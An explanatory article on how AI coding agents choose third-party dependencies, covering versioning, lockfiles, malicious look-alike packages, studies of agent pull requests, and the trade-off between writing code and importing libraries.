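# How coding agents choose third-party dependencies, and which supply-chain checks they skip

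## What adding a dependency involves

Almost every software project has dependencies, which are third-party packages that it needs in order to build, test or run. Developers used to choose these packages themselves, but coding agents now do a growing part of that job. A coding agent, such as Claude Code, is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to edit files, run commands and test its work. The program around the model, called the harness, runs the loop, supplies the tools and can block a tool call. The user usually asks for a feature without mentioning a package, which leaves several decisions to the agent. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) lists them: whether to use an outside library at all, which package to take, which version, whether something already in the project would serve, and how to record the choice.

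### One request, from prompt to installed package

Suppose a user working on a Python project asks a coding agent to "parse dates in these log files". Python's standard library, which comes with the language, includes a `datetime` module that reads dates in any format the programmer specifies in advance. The agent could write a few lines of code using that module, or it could propose python-dateutil, a popular package that extends `datetime` and recognizes many date formats automatically.

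An agent that decides to use a package can add it in two ways, which *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes. It can edit the manifest, the file in which a project declares its direct dependencies (`requirements.txt` or `pyproject.toml` in Python, `package.json` in JavaScript). Or it can run a package manager command such as `uv add python-dateutil`, which edits the manifest itself. The two methods can give different versions of the package. An agent that types a version into the manifest often takes the number from its training data, while a command without a version number makes the package manager look up the latest release in the registry, the service that distributes packages for a language (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript).

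Next, the package manager's resolver picks versions. python-dateutil is a direct dependency because the manifest names it. The metadata of version 2.9.0.post0, which Searchfox indexes, contains the line `six >=1.5`, so the package manager also installs a small package called six. Six is a transitive dependency, which means that another dependency requires it. The resolver searches for a set of versions that satisfies every such requirement at once, and many package managers then record the exact version of everything they installed in a lockfile. They read this file first on later installs, so a project can end up with an older release than the newest one its manifest allows, as Sharma and colleagues point out.

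Installing a package may also run code. Some packages include scripts that the package manager runs during installation, for instance to compile a component written in C, and these scripts have the same access to files and keys as the person or agent who started the install. npm ran them automatically until July 2026. Since version 12, it runs a dependency's scripts only if the project lists that package as approved in `package.json`, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that the same restriction applies to implicit builds of native code. npm skips blocked scripts silently, then lists them at the end for someone to review. Approving them takes one ordinary shell command, so an agent that can run `npm install` can presumably approve the scripts too, unless the harness stops it.

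### Version numbers, pins and ranges

Most packages number their releases using the convention in *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* (SemVer). A version such as 2.9.0 has a major number (2), a minor number (9) and a patch number (0). Maintainers raise the patch number for a bug fix that breaks nothing, the minor number for new functionality that leaves existing uses intact, and the major number for a change that may break code written against the old version. Below 1.0.0, anything may change at any time. Maintainers must never alter a released version, so a correction always gets a new number.

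Version numbers are promises by the maintainers. A release labeled as a patch can still break something, and the SemVer specification tells developers to verify that upgrades work as advertised.

A manifest can list a dependency as a bare name, which permits any version, as a pin such as `python-dateutil==2.9.0`, which permits exactly one, or as a range. In SemVer's example, a project uses a feature introduced in version 3.1.0 of a library, so it declares "at least 3.1.0, below 4.0.0", which allows bug fixes and new features but excludes the next breaking change. A pin gives everyone the same code, but someone has to edit the file to get fixes. A range allows fixes without an edit, but it can also let in a bad release. Pinning python-dateutil doesn't pin its dependency six, so the project needs a lockfile to keep that version fixed too.

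An agent's knowledge of a package can go out of date. The latest version of python-dateutil was 2.9.0 for more than two years, long enough for that number to enter a model's training data. Arch Linux's *python-dateutil 4.0.0-1* (2026) records a build of a new major version on 13 November 2026, and later that month Debian was also moving from 2.9.0 to version 4. Arch's listing for the new version no longer includes the package `six` as a runtime dependency. An agent that answers from memory would get both the version and the list of transitive dependencies wrong. However, an old version in a manifest is not always a mistake, because a SemVer range of at least 2.9.0 and below 3.0.0 deliberately excludes the new release.

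### Vulnerable packages and malicious ones

A security advisory is a public notice that certain versions of a package contain a flaw that an attacker could exploit. It normally gives the affected versions, the severity and, if there is one, the first version with a fix. Many advisories carry a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which lets different databases refer to the same flaw. CVE-2021-44228, for example, refers to a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j. Advisories come out after the release they concern, sometimes years after, so a fair assessment of an agent's choice considers only the advisories that existed when the agent made it. Singla and colleagues assessed choices this way and found that 2.46% of the dependencies that agents added or updated were versions already known to be vulnerable.

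A vulnerable package contains an unintentional flaw. The flaw does harm only if an attacker can reach it in the running program, and upgrading the package usually fixes it. A malicious package contains code that its author intended to be harmful, and that code can run during installation, before the agent has run any tests.

Several packages have imitated the name python-dateutil. In June 2026 the public database OSV listed one called python-dateutil2. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-6400* (2026), the package sends basic information about the host machine to an outsider when someone installs or imports it, and does nothing else. The entry classes it as probably a security test, of limited risk. A 2019 case was more serious. Someone uploaded python3-dateutil to PyPI, a plausible name because Linux distributions use it for their copy of the real package, as Heimes (2019) noted in *Developers are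 advised to purge these malicious packages*. Security Affairs reported that this package contained no malicious code itself but imported another, jeIlyfish, which tried to steal the victim's SSH and GPG keys. The name jeIlyfish has a capital I in place of the first l in the genuine jellyfish. Someone reading python3-dateutil's own source would have seen nothing worse than an odd import.

Upgrading doesn't help against a package like this. GitLab's *GMS-2019-3* (2019) marks every version of python3-dateutil as affected and advises replacing it. GitLab and OSV filed the two fakes under their own identifiers, so a check that searches only for CVE numbers could miss both. Some packages don't fit neatly into either kind, because an attacker can take over a genuine package and publish one bad version among many good ones.

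### The questions a careful engineer asks

OpenSSF's *Concise Guide for Evaluating Open Source Software* (2025) gives developers more than thirty rules to go through before they adopt a package. Most of the rules about choosing a package come down to six questions. The answers draw repeatedly on three databases: OSV, deps.dev and ecosyste.ms. The free service deps.dev shows a package's dependencies, its known vulnerabilities and its Scorecard, which is OpenSSF's automated rating of a project's security practices. ecosyste.ms indexes data on packages from many registries.

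| Question | Where the answer is | Could an agent with a shell and network access consult it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the project need it? | The project's code and manifest; the standard library's documentation | Yes, mostly without the network |
| Does anyone maintain it? | Release dates in the registry; commits in the source repository; the Scorecard on deps.dev | Yes |
| Does this version have known vulnerabilities? | OSV, deps.dev, ecosyste.ms | Yes |
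| What else does it bring? | The package's metadata; deps.dev; the lockfile after a trial install | Yes |
| Is the name right? | The registry entry, compared with the project's own website and repository | Yes |
| Does the license fit? | The license file and the registry's license field; the user's own rules | The license, yes; the rules only if someone has written them down |

An agent can therefore look up nearly everything in the table, as long as its harness allows network access. OSV and ecosyste.ms serve their records as JSON, which scripts can read directly. Sharma and colleagues recorded agents making similar lookups by running `npm view`, which prints a package's registry entry, and by querying the index of Maven Central, the main Java registry.

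Engineers still have to interpret the data they collect, and in the spring of 2026 the evidence on python-dateutil was mixed. ecosyste.ms' *python-dateutil* record, last updated on 30 April, lists about 1.04 billion downloads in a month, no advisories, and a latest release dated 1 March 2024. OpenSSF's guide recommends a release within the previous twelve months, so the package easily passed the test on popularity but failed the one on recent releases by more than a year. A month before that update, King (2026), in *Changes/DeprecatePython-dateutil*, had recorded a plan by the Linux distribution Fedora to mark the package as deprecated because its original project was unmaintained and "possibly with unaddressed security issues". If there were such issues, the lack of advisories would mean only that nobody had published any. An engineer could reasonably have rejected the package at that point,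 but would have had to reconsider by late November, when a version 4 was reaching two Linux distributions.

The databases have errors and gaps of their own. That ecosyste.ms record puts the last change to the source repository in May 2024, but its repository data was out of date, and another ecosyste.ms record shows a change in September 2025. The license field has a worse error, because ecosyste.ms converted the original entry, "Dual License", to "DOC". The same record also lists the Apache and BSD licenses, and Arch Linux's *python-dateutil 2.9.0-8* (2025) gives the same pair. Most companies accept both of these permissive licenses, but an automatic filter that read only the converted field might well refuse the package.

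The agent has to check the user's own files to see whether the project needs the package, because no database has that information. The standard library is enough if every line in the log files uses one date format, and if python-dateutil is already in the manifest, the agent can use it.

### Why a passing test reveals so little

A test runs the code and compares its output with what the programmer expected. It doesn't check whether a package is needed, well maintained or legally acceptable. For the log files, a test would feed in a line and check that the right date comes out. An agent could pass it with the standard library, a package the project already has, a new package that duplicates an old one, or a parser it wrote itself. It could also pass with a package whose license the user's company forbids, or with a version that has a published vulnerability, as long as the flaw doesn't affect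 the dates. Singla and colleagues, who propose a benchmark that scores these choices, add that an update can pass today and still make later repairs harder.

### AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests

Researchers need many real changes to find out what agents choose in practice, and several studies take theirs from the same dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It contains 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on the code-hosting site GitHub by 1 August 2025. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a project, which its maintainers can review, accept or reject. Most dependency research on this dataset uses a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's rough measure of popularity). For this subset, AIDev includes the changes to each file, the review comments and the history of events.

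Almost two thirds of the pull requests in the AIDev subset come from OpenAI Codex, all from the first eleven weeks after its release in mid-May 2025. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) counts 21,799 from Codex, 4,970 from GitHub Copilot, 4,827 from Devin, 1,541 from Cursor and 459 from Claude Code. An average across agents in AIDev therefore mostly reflects early Codex, and the models behind all of these pull requests are now more than a year old.

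AIDev identifies an agent's work by its bot account, by labels that the agent's platform attaches, or by data in the commits. It misses work that a developer produces with a local agent and submits under their own name without any of these traces. Figures also vary between studies because the collection has grown. The first release, which the same three researchers described in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), held 456,535 pull requests, or 7,122 when limited to popular repositories, for which the threshold was 500 stars. Some studies narrow the newer subset further. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2026) keep 26,760 pull requests in four programming languages.

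Singla and colleagues compare 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by humans, but they warn that nobody knows whether the two groups were doing the same kinds of tasks. Any difference between them may therefore come from the tasks as much as from who did them. AIDev also contains no log of the commands an agent ran, so it can show that an agent added a package at a certain version, but not whether the agent looked anything up first. Finding that out requires experiments that record full transcripts, like the one by Sharma and colleagues.

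## Writing the code or importing a library

An agent that needs a date parser or a login page can write one, import one, or use something already in the project. For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code requests such as "add user authentication" and recorded whether it built the feature itself or picked a tool.

### What Claude Code builds in new projects

Ong and Vikati prepared four starter repositories: a Next.js web application, a Python API, an app that runs entirely in the browser, and a command-line tool. They wrote 100 open-ended prompts in twenty categories, from databases to payments, without naming any tools. Three Claude models answered each applicable prompt three times. The researchers reset the repository after every answer so that one choice couldn't influence the next. A separate Claude Code process then read each response and recorded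 the main pick, which could be a package, a hosted service, or custom code that the agent wrote itself.

Of 2,430 responses, 2,073 contained an identifiable pick, and 252 of those picks (12%) were custom code. In another 136 responses the agent asked a clarifying question instead of choosing.

In July 2026 their firm, Amplifying, published results for two newer models on the same prompts. *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports that custom code made up 21.4% of Fable 5's picks, compared with 11% of Sonnet 4.5's. (The February report gives 9.5% for Sonnet 4.5 because it divides by all 810 responses, including those without a pick.) The table shows the share of custom code in six of the twenty categories, with the older models on the left.

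| Category | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty categories | 11% | 11.8% | 13.7% | 20.5% | 21.4% |
| Caching (storing results for reuse) | 0% | 27% | 33% | 46% | 57% |
| Observability (logs and error tracking) | 12% | 24% | 32% | 35% | 42% |
| Forms and validation | 18% | 15% | 27% | 59% | 48% |
| Authentication | 52% | 50% | 42% | 50% | 64% |
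| Email | 32% | 15% | 17% | 32% | 34% |
| Feature flags (switches for features) | 66% | 64% | 78% | 75% | 71% |

The rise is clear in caching and observability but not in email or authentication, although Amplifying says it holds within individual categories. Custom email code is about as common with Fable 5 as with Sonnet 4.5, and custom authentication became less common before it became more common. The samples are also small. Fable 5's 57% for caching is 16 picks out of 28, so one different pick would change it by almost four points.

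Amplifying attributes the change to the newer generation of models, since Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 have the same training cutoff and their results are within a point of each other. The two models agreed on whether to build or use a tool in 95% of 248 shared prompts, which is decent evidence that the result isn't specific to one model. However, Amplifying collected the older models' answers in February and Opus 4.8's in June, so updates to Claude Code may have contributed. All five models also come from Anthropic.

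Fable 5 gave fairly sensible reasons for writing its own caching code. When asked to "add caching" to the Python API, Sonnet 4.5 proposed Redis, a separate program that stores data in memory. Fable 5 instead wrote a small cache inside the application, on the grounds that the project had no Redis or database and that "in-memory is the right fit for a single-process deployment". It kept the interface small so that Redis could replace the cache once the application ran in several processes. Fable 5 named Redis as the eventual replacement for all sixteen of its custom caches, and it named some vendor this way in about a third of its custom builds across all categories.

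Fable 5's stated reason for writing its own authentication in the browser app was that Supabase, a hosted login service, needs an account and keys that only the user can create. The agent wrote login code that ran in the browser and left a place to add Supabase later. Nine of its 28 custom authentication picks stored login data in the browser. A login check that runs there is fine for a demonstration but can't protect real data, because visitors can change what runs in their own browsers. Amplifying advises developers to double-check any authentication the agent writes itself.

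In the explanations Amplifying quotes, the agent wrote about what was already running in the project and what it could set up without the user's help. It didn't mention security advisories, maintenance or the risk of a compromised package. These explanations may not be the actual reasons for its choices, since the agent writes them along with the code.

Those circumstances are typical of new projects. An established application may already run Redis and have a Supabase account, in which case the same reasoning would favor using them. The 21.4% figure therefore may not apply to mature projects, which Amplifying didn't test.

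"Custom" picks can also include dependencies. In the February study, every authentication pick for the Python API counted as custom, but Ong and Vikati describe those builds as using passlib and python-jose, packages that handle password hashing and signed tokens. The agent avoided an authentication service but still imported code for the hardest parts. Conversely, a pick such as GitHub Actions, which runs a project's tests on GitHub's servers, may add nothing to the manifest. The figures cover the choice between building and using a tool, which only partly overlaps with the choice between writing code and importing a package.

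Amplifying has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells tool vendors private benchmarks and advice on getting agents to pick their products. Vendors have more reason to buy these if they think agents are bypassing their products. But Amplifying published the February study's prompts and raw responses, so others can recount the picks. Ong and Vikati also reviewed fifty of the custom picks by hand and judged about 80% to be genuine builds, which suggests the true share is a little lower than reported.

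### How often agents add packages to existing projects

Twist and Zhang studied 26,760 AIDev pull requests from real projects in TypeScript and JavaScript, Python, Go and C#. Only 345 of them (1.3%) added a dependency, with 2,128 additions in total. New import statements for external packages appeared in 21.8% of pull requests, which suggests that agents mostly import packages a project already declares.

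Singla and colleagues counted 53,277 dependency changes by agents in an overlapping set of pull requests and classified 45% of them as additions. That is roughly 24,000 additions, eleven times Twist and Zhang's total.

Both teams used regular expressions to search changes to manifest files. Twist and Zhang extracted package names from the lines that each pull request added, and ignored lockfiles. Singla and colleagues labeled each manifest change across seven package ecosystems as an addition, a removal or a version update.

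Singla and colleagues count 24,000 additions and Twist and Zhang count 2,128. Part of the gap comes from coverage, because Singla and colleagues include all 33,596 pull requests in the AIDev subset, while Twist and Zhang leave out 6,836. But those 6,836 would have to average more than three additions each to account for the whole difference, which seems very unlikely because the ones Twist and Zhang kept averaged 0.08. The 1.3% and 45% figures can't be compared, because one team reports a share of pull requests and the other a share of changes. That doesn't explain the gap in the totals, which both count individual additions.

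Twist and Zhang probably missed many new dependencies in TypeScript and JavaScript. They found them in only 9 of 7,480 pull requests, even though 2,847 imported an external package. The manifest format could be the reason. In `package.json`, a line such as `"lodash": "~4.17.21"` is a dependency only because it sits under a heading like "dependencies". When an agent adds one package to an existing file, the added lines don't include the heading, so a parser that relies on it would miss the package. A C# project file labels each package on its own line, and C# has the highest rate of new dependencies of the four languages, at 6.1%. The nine TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests also averaged about eleven new packages each, which fits a parser that mainly caught newly created manifests.

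This explanation is an inference, and someone could test it by running Twist and Zhang's published code on a few known additions. They wrote unit tests and checked 100 diffs per language by hand, but they could have missed the problem if few of those diffs added a package to an existing manifest.

Singla and colleagues' total could overstate the number of separate decisions. If an agent decides to use a package and adds it to ten manifests in one repository, that one decision may count as ten additions. The human pull requests in their study average almost ten dependency changes each, compared with 1.6 for agents, so a few very large pull requests or repeated entries may account for much of the data.

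The share of agents' pull requests that add a dependency is therefore probably well above 1.3%, but these studies don't provide enough data to determine it. Twist and Zhang found about six additions per pull request that had any. As a rough illustration, if the 24,000 additions were grouped the same way, they would come from about 3,900 pull requests, or 12% of the total.

Even a perfect count wouldn't show how often agents chose to write code when they could have imported it. Many pull requests fix a bug or edit documentation and don't involve that choice. Twist and Zhang also point out that nobody has established how often a good developer should use libraries. They suggest that agents may add few packages because they have trouble installing them and resolving conflicts. If so, the low rate would reflect a practical limitation more than a cautious policy.

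### Whether agents find code that already exists

The easiest option is often to reuse a function that the project already has. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, measured how often agents do this. They used five established Python libraries to create 75 chains of five programming tasks, in which each task builds on the agent's earlier work. The instructions describe the desired behavior but don't name the existing library functions that would help. The reuse rate is the share of functions called in a reference solution that the agent's solution also calls.

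The best of eight combinations of model and harness, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash in the OpenCode harness, missed 24.3% of the reusable functions in the original repository and 13.6% of the functions it had written itself in earlier tasks. Qwen3.7-plus missed about half of the repository's reusable functions in both harnesses.

Agents often didn't read the relevant functions in the repository. Averaged over all the combinations, they read 83.6% of these functions during the first task but only 35.4% during the fifth. They also didn't always reuse the functions they found. Agents opened nearly all of their own earlier functions in every task, but the share they reused fell from 83.9% in the second task to 69.1% in the fifth.

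A missed function isn't necessarily a mistake, since the agent may have found another good solution. Ma and colleagues therefore counted a duplicate only when the agent skipped a function but called at least 80% of the functions that the skipped one calls. By the fifth task, 50.8% of the chains contained at least one duplicate, up from 13.8% after the first. The share of tests that agents passed barely changed.

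In another experiment with Qwen3.7-plus, giving the agent a short list of its earlier functions raised reuse of them from 30.0% to 67.8%. When the agent got the complete source code instead, reuse was 29.2%, no better than when it got nothing. Only the list came with encouragement to reuse the functions, which may explain part of the increase.

Ma and colleagues studied functions inside a repository, which can be hard to find. Agents can also overlook packages, even though these should be easier to find because a project's manifest lists them in one place. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a library with each programming problem. When briefly instructed to use the library and write little code, GPT-5.6 Luna didn't open the library in 24% of trials. Luna tended to search the library's files for names it expected, so it didn't use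 features it didn't recall. More detailed instructions reduced the problem.

### Karpathy's case for rewriting simple functions

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that developers should import fewer libraries and have language models write simple functionality instead. He was responding to the compromise of LiteLLM, a Python package for calling many AI models, which Willison (2026) covered on 24 March. Karpathy called such attacks "basically the scariest thing imaginable in modern software", as quoted in the newsletter article *Andrej Karpathy Warns of "Software Horror" After Massive Python Supply Chain Attack*.

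Karpathy worries that installing any dependency can bring in a poisoned package from deep in its dependency tree. A developer who needs one small function takes on the risk of the whole tree. Karpathy prefers to "yoink" the function, which means having a model copy or recreate it inside the project's own code. The project then has fewer outside packages that an attacker could take over, and the developer can read everything that runs.

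He limits the advice to simple functionality. Rhodes agrees in *PyPI supply chain attack via litellm and the dependency risk problem*, giving parsing a configuration file and calling a web address as examples. A test that Karpathy had proposed earlier helps determine what counts as simple. As gu-log's *Karpathy* (2026) recounts it, the test is whether someone could copy a function without understanding the rest of the code or importing anything new. A parser for one date format passes easily, but a function that depends on twenty others in its library fails, and a model that extracts it will end up copying half the library.

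Rhodes adds that the risk continues after installation. A manifest entry such as `litellm>=1.64.0` accepts every later release, including one from an attacker who has taken over the maintainer's account. This is a good argument against loose ranges but a weaker one for rewriting the package, because a pin and a lockfile also keep out new releases until someone chooses to update.

The case for rewriting depends on models being able to produce adequate code at low cost, and Orlanski and colleagues have some evidence on this. They had three inexpensive models solve 242 programming problems, once with an established library and once without. The agents passed 85.4% of the tests with the library and 86.4% without it, a difference within the margin of error. An average solution cost $0.24 with the library and $0.10 without. The agents used two to three times as many tokens with a library, depending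 on the model, perhaps because they had to read its documentation and source.

The agents also wrote more complicated programs without the library. On a scale where 100 means as simple as an expert's solution, they scored 46.3 without it and 61.5 with it. People have to review and maintain the extra code. The researchers chose only problems that a programmer can reasonably solve without a library. Their results support Karpathy on the effort needed to get simple code working, but they didn't measure security or maintainability, so it's still unclear how much work that code takes afterwards.

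### What a project loses by writing its own code

Custom code doesn't receive security advisories. If someone publishes an advisory for python-dateutil, a scanner can alert every project that has an affected version installed. The scanner looks for a package name and version, so it won't alert a project where a model copied the same faulty logic. The copy stays vulnerable until someone in the project notices. This applies particularly to "yoinked" code, which can inherit a library's flaws but doesn't receive its fixes.

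A custom function also has no outside maintainers or users to find its bugs. In *The Scariest Line of Code in JavaScript*, Novati (2026) goes further than Karpathy and argues that AI is making `npm install` obsolete. One of his examples is axios, a JavaScript package for web requests that attackers compromised in March 2026. But he also reports that the security company Socket flagged the malicious versions within minutes. Many people watch a package like axios, which has more than 100 million weekly downloads.

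Attackers have less reason to study custom code that only one project runs, whereas a flaw in a popular package lets them attack thousands of projects at once. This protection may be weakening because people can now use language models to automate the search for vulnerabilities, as Pointers Gone Wild's *Dependencies are a Liability* (2026) notes. The same essay recommends running every program in a sandbox by default, so that it needs permission to read personal files. A sandbox would limit the damage from a poisoned package without requiring anyone to rewrite it, and would also help when custom code has a flaw.

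New code may also repeat mistakes that library authors fixed years ago. For example, an ECDSA signature, a common type of digital signature, consists of two numbers, and the verifier must reject it if either is zero. A verifier that omits this check can accept forgeries, yet still pass a test that uses only genuine signatures and ordinary corrupted ones. A developer who asked an agent to "verify the webhook" (an automatic message from another service) probably doesn't know to test for zero, as an experienced cryptographer would.

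In one example from the benchmark that Singla and colleagues propose, the agent has to verify ECDSA signatures on webhooks. It passes if it uses an approved cryptography library and fails if it writes its own cryptography. In another example, the agent has to fix date parsing in a project that already has python-dateutil, and it fails if it adds another package or writes a new parser.

The software blog zwischenzugs argues that developers underestimate the burden of dependencies. Each package creates recurring work, such as assessing advisories, updating versions, handling breaking changes and checking licenses. The blog also concedes that custom code is often poorly reviewed and tested, and that writing it yourself doesn't make it secure. Both points are sound, so the choice should depend on how hard the function is to get right and how much work the package creates.

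### A simple cost comparison

Over a period of T years, the two options cost roughly:

- Writing: W + T × (U + D)
- Importing: V + T × (M + C)

W is the cost of writing and reviewing the code, U is the yearly cost of maintaining it, and D is the expected yearly loss from its defects. V is the cost of vetting the package, M is the yearly cost of updating it and fixing its ordinary flaws, and C is the expected yearly loss from a compromise. An expected loss is the probability of an event times the damage it would do. For simplicity, the formula leaves out any damage the package's ordinary flaws do before they are fixed.

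The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works. They are based on a three-year period and an engineer who costs $100 an hour. The date helper reads one known format, and the signature verifier checks whether a webhook came from a payment company.

| | Date helper | Signature verification |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and review (W) | $50 | $1,600 |
| Upkeep per year (U) | $20 | $400 |
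| Defects per year (D) | 5% × $500 = $25 | 5% × $100,000 = $5,000 |
| **Writing, three years** | **$185** | **$17,800** |
| Vetting (V) | $100 | $400 |
| Updating per year (M) | $60 | $200 |
| Compromise per year (C) | 0.1% × $50,000 = $50 | 0.1% × $50,000 = $50 |
| **Importing, three years** | **$430** | **$1,150** |

With these numbers, the project should write the date helper and import the signature verifier. The expected loss from a compromise is the same in both columns because a malicious package can steal the same files and keys whatever it claims to do. The loss from a defect is much larger for the verifier because a forged payment message can cost money, while a wrong date only spoils a report.

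The result for signatures doesn't depend much on the guesses. Even if the custom verifier had no defects, writing and maintaining it would cost $2,800, more than importing. Writing it would be cheaper only if the chance of a compromise exceeded 11% a year. The choice is closer for the date helper. Importing would be cheaper if the logs contained many formats and time zones, and the yearly chance of a costly error rose from 5% to above about 21%.

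The project bears most of these costs after the agent has finished. The agent's work on a date helper might cost a few cents, so a developer would be no more likely to spot a bad choice from the bill for the task than from the tests.

The comparison also changes if python-dateutil is already in the project. Someone should already have vetted it, and the project already bears the cost of updating it and the risk of depending on it. Using it for one more function adds almost nothing to those costs, so it is cheaper than even the $185 custom helper. The agent can check whether it is there by reading the manifest before writing any code.

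## Which package the agent picks, and whether it checks maintenance

An agent that decides to import a date parser usually has to choose the package itself, because the user hasn't named one. Python-dateutil, Arrow and Pendulum can all read the dates in a log file.

### What steers the choice

A language model writes a package name as it writes any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. If thousands of tutorials in its training data use python-dateutil to parse dates in Python, the model is likely to write that name when asked to do the same. Ong considers training data the biggest influence on Claude Code's picks in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*. When Ong reworded a request, the agent picked the same tool about 76% of the time.

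Frequency alone can't explain the picks, though. Redux, Express and Jest were standard JavaScript tools for years and appear in a lot of older code. Yet Ong reports no Redux picks in 88 responses about managing application state and no Express picks in 119 about building an API. Jest got 4% of the testing picks, while the newer Vitest got 59%. Ong attributes this to more recent training data. Later stages of training could also have shifted the preferences, and nobody has separated the two effects. Amplifying found that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which have the same training cutoff, chose the same tool on only 80% of the prompts they shared. Asked for a feature flag service, Fable 5 chose PostHog nine times out of nine, while Opus 4.8 split its picks among three vendors.

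The project's own files also affect which package the agent is likely to pick. Ong quotes an excerpt from Claude Code's system prompt in which Anthropic tells the agent to use existing libraries and never to assume that a library is available, "even if it is well known". If ten files in a repository import Arrow, the agent reads that name several times before it writes any code. An empty project has no such cue, so the agent chooses based on its preferences from training.

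Agents also read documentation during the task, and vendors now write some of it for them. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) quotes Alon Hertz, a security researcher, who says that agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth". His team traced real installations to the agents Claude, Codex and Hermes. This shows that agents install what documentation recommends, which attackers can also exploit, but it doesn't show how often reading documentation changes an agent's choice.

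Ease of setup matters when the agent has a workable alternative. Fable 5 rejected Supabase in one project because only the user could create the account. In the Next.js project, it picked Better Auth, a login library that keeps its data in the project's own database, five times and the hosted service Clerk once. Stripe also needs an account and keys, but a project can't process credit cards by itself, and Fable 5 chose Stripe for every payment request.

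### Library preferences of models without tools

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without tools or project files. The researchers used 525 Python tasks from a benchmark whose descriptions did not name any library from the reference solution. They told each model to use an external library and collected three answers per task. They also asked for the initial code of five kinds of new project, 100 times per model.

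All eight models used the same three libraries most often: NumPy for numerical arrays, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. They used NumPy in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution doesn't use it. They used pandas in 58% of tasks but never used Polars, a newer library with similar functions that was gaining GitHub stars twice as fast. For a new web server, the models used Flask in 88% of responses and the newer FastAPI in 9%, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI slightly more often than Flask.

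Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries, close to the 34 in the reference solutions to the same 525 tasks. This weakens the comparison Twist and colleagues draw with the more than 7,000 Python libraries that pass 100,000 downloads a month. The NumPy result is better evidence of a habit, but a solution that differs from the reference isn't necessarily worse, and rapid growth in stars doesn't prove that Polars would have suited the task. The instruction to use an external library could also have encouraged overuse, although the researchers saw similar preferences when they varied its wording.

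The researchers had each model rank the best libraries for the five projects, then compared the ranking with what the model used in its code. The model's recommendations had a statistically significant correlation with its actual use in only 9 of 40 combinations of model and project. A developer who asks a model which library is best may therefore get a sensible answer, but the model may import a different library when it writes the code.

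### The wider range in agents' pull requests

Agents working in real repositories import far more libraries. Twist and Zhang counted 3,988 distinct external libraries in the AIDev pull requests they studied, 948 of them in Python. They suggest that detailed project context and greater autonomy encourage agents to use a wider range of libraries.

Differences between projects could produce this range even if the model's preferences stayed the same. The pull requests come from 1,832 repositories, and in most of them developers had chosen the libraries before the agent started work. An agent that always followed the existing imports would use Flask in one project and FastAPI in the next, so the combined list would be long. The 948 Python libraries amount to fewer than two per Python repository. Twist and Zhang didn't attempt the experiment needed to separate the project's influence from the agent's,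 which would give one model the same task with and without a repository.

The count probably includes some code that isn't external. `github.com/microsoft/typescript-go` is among the most-imported Go libraries, but it is a compiler that few other projects would import. Go code refers to packages in its own repository by their full import path, so the parser may have counted a project's internal code as a library.

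New dependencies are closer to a real choice by the agent. Twist and Zhang found 1,119 different packages among the 2,128 additions they detected, but they attribute much of this variety to a few pull requests that created whole projects. In Python projects, agents most often added familiar packages such as requests, openai, numpy and pandas. Agents may thus have strong defaults for common jobs and use many other packages only once or twice.

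### Near-total defaults and where they change

Amplifying's experiments with starter repositories show those defaults more directly. Many of the picks are services, but choosing Stripe, for example, usually means installing its package too. Fable 5 chose GitHub Actions in all 55 picks for automated testing and deployment, and Stripe in all 21 picks for payments. In February, the older Claude models had chosen GitHub Actions 94% of the time and Stripe 91%. With only 21 picks, a model that chooses Stripe around 90% of the time could choose it every time by chance.

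The most common pick changed with the type of project in 13 of 20 categories. The table shows Fable 5's top pick for some of these categories in three starter repositories. A dash means the category didn't apply.

| Category | Next.js application | Python API | Browser app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and deployment automation | GitHub Actions 100% | GitHub Actions 100% | GitHub Actions 100% |
| Payments | Stripe 100% | – | Stripe 100% |
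| Test framework | Vitest 80% | pytest 100% | Vitest 80% |
| Database library | Drizzle 93% | SQLAlchemy 73% | – |
| File storage | Cloudflare R2 40% | AWS S3 69% | Supabase Storage 33% |
| Email | Resend 86% | Custom code 60% | Resend 47% |

Some of these changes were inevitable because pytest tests Python code and Drizzle is a JavaScript library. The changes in file storage and email are more informative because the same services work with either language. Amplifying attributes the email change to the Python server being able to send its own mail, whereas the platforms that usually host Next.js applications can't keep the necessary connection open.

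The choice also depends on which company's agent the developer uses. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compares OpenAI Codex, running GPT-5.3, with Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, on 60 prompts across five repositories. The agents had the same top answer in seven of twelve categories. In six of those the answer was custom code, and in the other, log collection, it was Grafana.

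Two of the largest gaps involve products that the agents' makers own. Claude Code recommended Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic had acquired, in 63% of responses, compared with 13% for Codex. Codex recommended Statsig, a feature flag service that OpenAI had acquired, in 27% of responses, and Claude Code never did. Amplifying warns that these are only correlations. *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) supports that caution. It reports that the two Chinese models picked Bun in three or four of ten responses and Statsig in 17–24%, although their makers own neither product.

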